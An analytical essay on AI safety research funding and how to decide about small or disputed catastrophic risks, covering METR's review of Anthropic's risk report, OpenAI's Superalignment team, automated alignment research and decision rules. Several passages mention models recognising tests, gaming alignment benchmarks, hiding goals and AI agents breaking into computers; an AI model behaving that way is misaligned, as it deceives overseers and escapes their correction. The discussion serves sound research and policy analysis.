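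This evidence is important because limited capability provides some protection, and AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make their systems more capable. It also means that today's low risk doesn't prove that safety research works. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

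In its report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

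Suppose each of the four lines of evidence has a one in four chance of looking reassuring even when a model is badly misaligned. All four would mislead in one case in 256 if they fail independently, but could mislead in as many as one in four if they fail for a shared reason, such as the model recognising when people are examining it. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of the report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they are scaled up.

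METR's review also has limits. It was lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. They found too little evidence to rely on alignment training, but did not find that it had failed.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, finds that AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

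So far, the failures that people have seen and can measure look fairly easy to reduce. Nobody knows how hard it is to fix failures that a capable model hides, because a successful fix and a failed one would look the same from outside. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's approach is great if the problems are difficult but within range of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond that range. Nothing published in 2026 rules out either possibility.

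### Researchers, computers and access

The shortage of experienced AI safety researchers is easy to underestimate. A recent experiment compared AI agents with 28 human researchers described as experienced, who averaged two and a half years in the field. A funder who doubled the field's budget tomorrow would be hiring people with no experience, to be supervised by people with two or three years of it.

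Researchers outside the AI companies also lack access to the companies' data and knowledge. They can experiment on open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, so Nvidia's promised computing time will be useful to them. But no university can buy access to half a billion of Anthropic's transcripts. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues that outside scientists struggle to contribute because they know much less about what happens inside the companies. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports, which omit much of the practical detail. Publishing more would make existing research more useful at very little cost.

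Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, began partly as safety work by Paul Christiano and others, and it later made language models follow instructions well enough to be sold as products. Whether such research does more good than harm depends on how much it reduces the danger compared with how much it advances AI's capabilities. People who want to slow AI down sometimes conclude that it does more harm.

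Suppose an extra year before dangerous AI arrives would remove a tenth of the risk, or about 0.2 percent per week. A project that directly removes 1 percent of the risk is then worth doing if it brings dangerous AI forward by a week, but not if it brings it forward by more than about five weeks. Nobody can measure either effect well, so it makes sense to prefer projects with no obvious commercial use, but this uncertainty doesn't justify giving up on the others.

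Other measures reduce capability outright. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after this year's incidents. Companies can do this without new researchers if they are willing to lose time.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027.

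OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI had promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Before then, the team published some research, including experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence.

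OpenAI's pledge of resources to safety, the best known of its kind, mostly didn't turn into research. The safety team had to compete for chips with products that made money, and it lost. Talent wasn't the obstacle, since OpenAI had put one of the most respected scientists in the field in charge. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging.

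The pledge was also weakly worded, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, not of whatever it would have later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is a fortieth of the total after three years. A pledge of a share of current use, checked by an auditor, would be much harder to erode, but it would still depend on the company keeping it in place. Calvin complains that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

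### Getting AI to do the research

OpenAI's team, which no longer exists, argued that if AI systems can do safety research, funders can buy more of it by paying for computing power, and the shortage of people matters much less. Resolution, which holds Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant, is now betting on a version of this idea.

AI agents can already reduce some well-understood faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that each tried to train one known fault out of a model. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. The agents raised scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The agents' best methods could beat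 the ideas of 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

The contest wasn't quite fair, because the humans got one shot at an idea while the agents could test theirs and try again. But the reason to use agents is that they can repeat trials cheaply and without tiring. The result is about as close as anyone has come to showing that more computing power can directly improve safety.

It worked because someone had already defined each fault and built a test that could score the fix. The same agents could presumably improve scores on a capability benchmark just as well. Cotra points out that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to game the tests.

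Much of the important work has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which AI agents run alignment experiments, use the results to argue that each new generation of agents is safe, and gradually take over the research. It concludes that the plan could convince people that a severely misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. People are bad at judging this kind of research, so errors would get through. Humans make such errors too, but an AI's mistakes may be unlike any a human would make, and reviewers aren't trained to spot those.

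In most fields people would discover the error and try again, but here they might discover it only when the system they had approved did something irreversible. The evidence is also hard to combine, for the same reason that Anthropic's four lines of evidence are. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a useful extra check but plainly not an independent one.

Automation may therefore speed up capability research before it speeds up safety research. AI has improved most at tasks whose results a computer can check, which include much of capability research but not judging whether a safety argument holds up. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) found in October that progress in capabilities had already outpaced several risk management practices.

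The prospect of automating research is a reason to save some money for later, when the same sum may buy far more of it. But people have to work out how to check the machines' output before relying on it, so that work can't wait until the machines are available. It is a clear case of both course setting and serial depth, and probably the best use of scarce human researchers now.

### How to find out whether money buys safety

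Jones had no measurements to support his figures for how much spending reduces the risk, and there still aren't any. Researchers could get some fairly cheaply. They could, for example, plant hidden faults in many models, give the models to independent teams with budgets of $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, and count how many faults each team finds.

If the effort needed to find a fault is spread over a thousandfold range in the way Cotton-Barratt assumes, teams should find about another third of the faults with each tenfold increase in budget within that range. If teams with $10 million find no more faults than teams with $100,000, money isn't the constraint. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so success in finding them would be weaker evidence than failure.

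Testing whether alignment methods carry over to later models requires a different experiment. A company could apply its current methods unchanged to its next two or three models and measure whether they still work, both in tests and in real use. If the rate of serious unauthorised actions per million tasks kept falling in both settings as the models became more capable and had more access, it would be hard to explain the decline as merely the result of models detecting that they were being tested. If the rate fell in tests but stayed level in real use, that would be a very bad sign.

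None of this will persuade outsiders unless they can see the data. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can disagree with the conclusions and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify or refute.

A future review that reversed METR's reasoning should persuade people more than any other result. If independent evaluators with full access examined a model that clearly could cause a catastrophe, and judged the risk low because its training and safeguards had withstood determined attempts to break them, the case for spending far more on research into such training and safeguards would be very strong.

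## How to act on small or disputed probabilities

Governments have to decide how to respond to AI risk before anyone has measured how large it is or how much research would reduce it. Two officials who agree on the facts can still choose differently because they follow different rules for risks that are very small or very hard to estimate. One may think a 1 percent chance of extinction justifies a lot of spending, while the other may think a number with so little evidence behind it shouldn't affect the budget at all.

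### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The *expected value* of an option is its average result, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of two charities, one that saves one person for certain and another that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. The second charity will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so a donor who goes by expected value should choose it.

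A 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 80 million deaths on average, which is worse than a disaster certain to kill 50 million. For longtermists, who also count future generations, even a one in a billion chance of extinction can outweigh almost everything else a government does.

This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if God very probably doesn't exist. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares believing to buying a lottery ticket. If the prize is infinite, the ticket has infinite expected value, however small the chance of winning. A modern version, called Pascal's mugging, works with a finite prize. A stranger asks for your money and promises to use magic to give you an enormous reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise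 a reward large enough to make paying him look worthwhile.

Few people would pay, but it is hard to say why not. One answer, which goes back to Jean d'Alembert in 1761, is that people should ignore any probability below some threshold. But people can divide most risks into pieces small enough to ignore. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* roughly estimates that someone who crosses a British road without looking has an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A person who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 would never look. Crossing like that once a day for 60 years would give them about a one in six chance of serious injury.

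Another answer is to put an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. But if the limit is very high, tiny probabilities can still determine what to do, and if it is low, it seems to imply that beyond some point further deaths hardly matter. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes that it is better to let tiny probabilities count than to accept the problems that come with refusing. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that people would then have to spend their lives chasing minute chances of infinite value, because nobody can be completely sure that it is impossible. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, that a rational person may give tiny probabilities more or less weight, within limits.

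### Why a 1 percent risk is different

Policymakers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because a 1 percent risk is far too large to raise the problem. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than that in any given year. They pay more than the average loss, since the insurer has to cover its costs, but they accept the price because losing a house would ruin them.

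Airlines guard against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. If an airline with 1,000 flights a day accepted a 1 percent chance of a crash on each, it would lose ten planes a day on average.

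*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* therefore suggests one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should dismiss a risk just because it is small. The sceptics' median forecast of 0.12 percent for existential catastrophe is 1,200 times that threshold. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly argues that it is hard to find a rule that excludes work on extinction risks without also excluding seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

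Kosonen treats the size of the risk and the difference anyone can make to it as separate objections. Even in Jones's pessimistic baseline, spending $100 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 100,000, which is still above the threshold. One researcher's share of that reduction would be far below the threshold, but so is one person's chance of deciding a national election. A government chooses whether to fund a whole programme, so it should judge the programme's total effect.

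A reader's reply to the same essay proposes instead to test a probability by how well evidence supports it. If astronomers calculated from long observation that a telescope had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, people could trust that number. A made-up number could be wrong by a factor of millions. By this test, the problem with a 1 percent estimate of AI risk is that nobody can show it is accurate.

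### Chappell's argument for caution

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, thinks people don't need a precise number. When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell which of two things they mean. They may deny that there is any risk worth mentioning, or they may accept that there is one and think people should ignore it anyway. He finds both positions unreasonable. His own argument has four premises:

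1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing makes it impossible in principle, and we shouldn't assume that society will prevent it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
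3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose their power over the world.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of power. Such risks call for urgent investigation and some precautions.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for both. He doesn't say which precautions to take or how much to spend, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

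The premise about timing is much easier to accept now than it was a few years ago. The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "can't be confident". Chappell's 1 percent is the chance that someone builds superintelligence, not the chance that it kills everyone. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving superintelligence, the risk would be 0.1 percent. That is still a thousand times higher than one in a million, so the argument holds, but it does require an estimate of how likely humanity is to survive.

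Two commenters who objected gave different answers to Chappell's question. Vasco Grilo accepts that the risk should count but puts the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. At $10 million a life, eliminating that risk would be worth about $340 million to Americans. If his number is right, he has good reason not to call the work urgent. The other, an AI researcher who posts as fergusq, also thinks the risk is very small, because today's language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires. The researcher adds that even if the risk were 1 percent, AI safety would be a poor use of charitable money, since nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist and many organisations already work on AI safety.

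Chappell's question leaves out this last possibility. Someone can believe that the risk is real and should count, and still think more spending wouldn't reduce it. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. His argument therefore supports finding out whether anything would help, but not any particular programme.

Chappell argued in an earlier essay, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, that few people can be confident the risk is negligible. Different ways of estimating the chance of a global catastrophe give different answers. Humanity's record of never having wiped itself out is reassuring, but many AI experts are worried, and earlier human-like species fared badly beside more intelligent rivals. Someone who doesn't know which approach is best should give each some weight. For example, a person who is 90 percent sure of an approach that implies no risk, and gives 10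 percent to one that implies a 10 percent risk, should put the risk at 1 percent. Chappell considers anything from 0.1 to 5 percent this century reasonable, though he admits these are "basically made-up numbers". He thinks it would be imprudent to spend nothing on prevention or to spend nearly all the world's resources on it.

This method makes it hard to dismiss anything many people believe. Another commenter asked whether Chappell's readers should also give Hinduism more than a 1 percent chance of being true, since 1.2 billion people believe in it and the stakes are high. David Mathers replied that advanced AI, unlike the supernatural, breaks no known law of physics, and that some of the world's most successful companies are trying to build it. That is a good reason to give the worried experts some weight, but it doesn't establish how much.

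### Whether the estimates are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

- **Past cases.** A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Its estimate might change by 20 percent if it used different data, which is accurate enough to set a price. There are no similar cases for AI. The extinction of other animals and the Industrial Revolution tell us nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.
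- **A tested theory.** Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them work out how often large ones should happen. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which nobody has an equivalent theory.
- **A forecaster's record.** People might trust an unexplained forecast from someone who has usually been right. But success at predicting elections says little about extinction, and a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers.

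Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a number below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to reliably distinguish this person from one who always gives the true probability. So if one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent and another at one in a million, we can't tell from their records whom to believe.

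Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their time with others who agree. Forecasters also lose heavily in scoring when they give a near-zero chance to something that then happens, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government should be able to justify restrictions to the people burdened by them, and that a guess isn't enough justification. In their view, those who want restrictions must first defend their estimates.

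Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that giving a probability doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a fair coin, and also for a biased coin when you don't know which side it favours. People who refuse to give numbers have to use words like "unlikely", which can mean 5 percent or 25. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such numbers are meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that they aren't, but object that estimates of AI risk have no reliable basis.

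Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that forecasts can be useful even without clear past cases. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website. In mid-December 2021, its users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. But those forecasters could follow the news and learned the answer within weeks, while people who forecast extinction get no such correction.

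Hickman's stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A reader commenting on their essay made the same complaint. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The argument about forecasting records also applies to low estimates, since no record can show that an estimate of one in a million is right.

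Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification makes most sense for measures that restrict people, such as a ban on open models. It is a much weaker objection to research funding, which costs taxpayers money but doesn't forbid anything. They want governments to fund more research on AI risks, so they don't think a government needs a reliable probability before it does anything.

### Three rules, one decision

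*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes several rules for choosing under uncertainty, including these three:

- **Expected value.** Use rough probabilities anyway, and choose the option with the best average result.
- **Precaution.** Look at the worst that could happen under each option, and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule "maximin".
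- **Least regret.** Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been in the same situation. Choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse precaution with least regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. The legal precautionary principle is also looser than the rule above. It lets governments act against a serious danger before the science is settled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle could in theory require governments to regulate AI.

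Suppose a government must either fund a research programme now or wait. The programme costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The table gives the loss in four possible situations.

| Situation | Loss if it funds | Loss if it waits | Regret if it funds | Regret if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Research would prevent a catastrophe | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 999 |
| Nothing would prevent a catastrophe | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
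| Research would cause a catastrophe | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 | 0 |

If AI is either harmless or dangerous in a way that research can fix, precaution favours funding a research programme, because the worst loss is 1 with the programme and 1,000 without it. Least regret also favours funding, and so does expected value if the chance of a preventable catastrophe is above 0.1 percent.

If the government also considers the possibility that nothing would prevent a catastrophe, precaution now favours waiting, because the worst loss is 1,001 with the programme and 1,000 without it. This is absurd, since the government would give up a chance of survival to save a little money in a future where everyone dies anyway. Least regret avoids this mistake because it excludes losses that the government can't prevent.

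But the least-regret rule also switches to waiting if there is any possibility that research would cause a catastrophe, because the largest regret is then 1,001 for funding and 999 for waiting. One far-fetched story is enough to change the answer, since the rule ignores how likely the story is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) examines versions of these rules that give each situation a weight, including a weight for surprises that nobody has thought of. The weights would stop far-fetched stories from deciding everything, but someone has to choose them, and they may be as hard to defend as probabilities.

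An expected-value calculation can cover all four situations. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a preventable catastrophe, a 0.5 percent chance of an unpreventable one, and a 0.1 percent chance that research would cause one. The average loss is then 7 with the programme and 10 without it, so the government should fund it. If the chance that research would cause a catastrophe rises above 0.4 percent, waiting is better.

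Safety research could realistically cause a catastrophe. It can make AI more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and early mistakes could send a young field in the wrong direction. So anyone who wants more research has to believe that it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. This seems very likely to be true of most safety research, but it is still a judgement about probabilities, and precaution was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

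Stronger interventions have worse possible outcomes. A ban on superintelligence might lead a less careful group to build it in secret, leave the world without a cure for an engineered pandemic, or give a government enforcement powers it never gives up. Barnett raises a more ordinary concern in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, that society usually regulates new technology too heavily and that campaigning for AI rules would make this worse. Supporters and opponents of a ban can each describe a future in which the other side's policy kills everyone. "Better safe than sorry" doesn't help them choose, because they disagree about which policy is safe.

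Expected value is the best of the three rules, even though the numbers it relies on are poor, because it at least makes people say how likely they think each outcome is. Poor numbers rarely change the decision about cheap measures, but they could easily reverse the decision about a ban or a long slowdown, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism matters much more for those policies.

### How far to trust long arguments

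AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, so every estimate of the risk depends on an argument, usually with several steps. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, for instance, argues step by step from the difficulty of aligning AI to humanity's loss of power by 2100. Sceptics tend to distrust arguments like this, and an error in one step can invalidate the conclusion.

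Uncertainty about each step also makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose an argument has three steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of being true. The average chance for each step is 50 percent, so the average risk is 12.5 percent. But the risk is 73 percent if all three steps have the high value, and about 8 percent or less in the other seven combinations. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses this kind of reasoning to reach a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concludes that the true risk is probably below 3 percent.

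For a decision based on expected value, the average is still the right number, because the rare bad combination accounts for most of the risk, nearly three quarters of the average in the example. Bates's point does show why it would be valuable to learn which combination is real. Evidence that even one step has the low value would rule out the 73 percent case.

Many people worried about AI say their view doesn't depend on a single chain of steps. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* explains that people reach this view by combining many pieces of evidence, and that a tidy list of premises mainly helps to organise discussion. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) counts at least six serious arguments, any of which a person could accept without the others. Six independent arguments that each implied a 1 percent risk would together imply nearly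 6 percent. However, the arguments overlap, so one mistake could undermine several of them. The number of arguments is also weak evidence, because people who believe in the danger spend years developing arguments for it, while most sceptics work on something else.

Any argument might also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks that possibility often matters more than the original calculation when a disaster is very unlikely. For example, Grilo estimates a risk of one in ten million. If there is a 1 percent chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 percent, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a thousand times higher. The same correction lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90 percent risk but has only a 20 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is otherwise 1 percent,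 the overall risk is about 19 percent.

People who distrust long arguments therefore have reason to doubt both near-certain doom and near-certain safety. They still can't give a precise probability, because they have to guess how likely an argument is to be wrong and what the risk would be if it is.

Direct evidence can replace some steps in the argument. AI agents broke into other people's computers without permission in 2026, so nobody needs a theory any more to show that they sometimes do this. There is no comparable evidence that an AI system could hide its goals for years or overcome a determined human response. Researchers can partly test the first, but nobody can safely run a full test of the second, so decisions about the most extreme risks will have to rely partly on argument.
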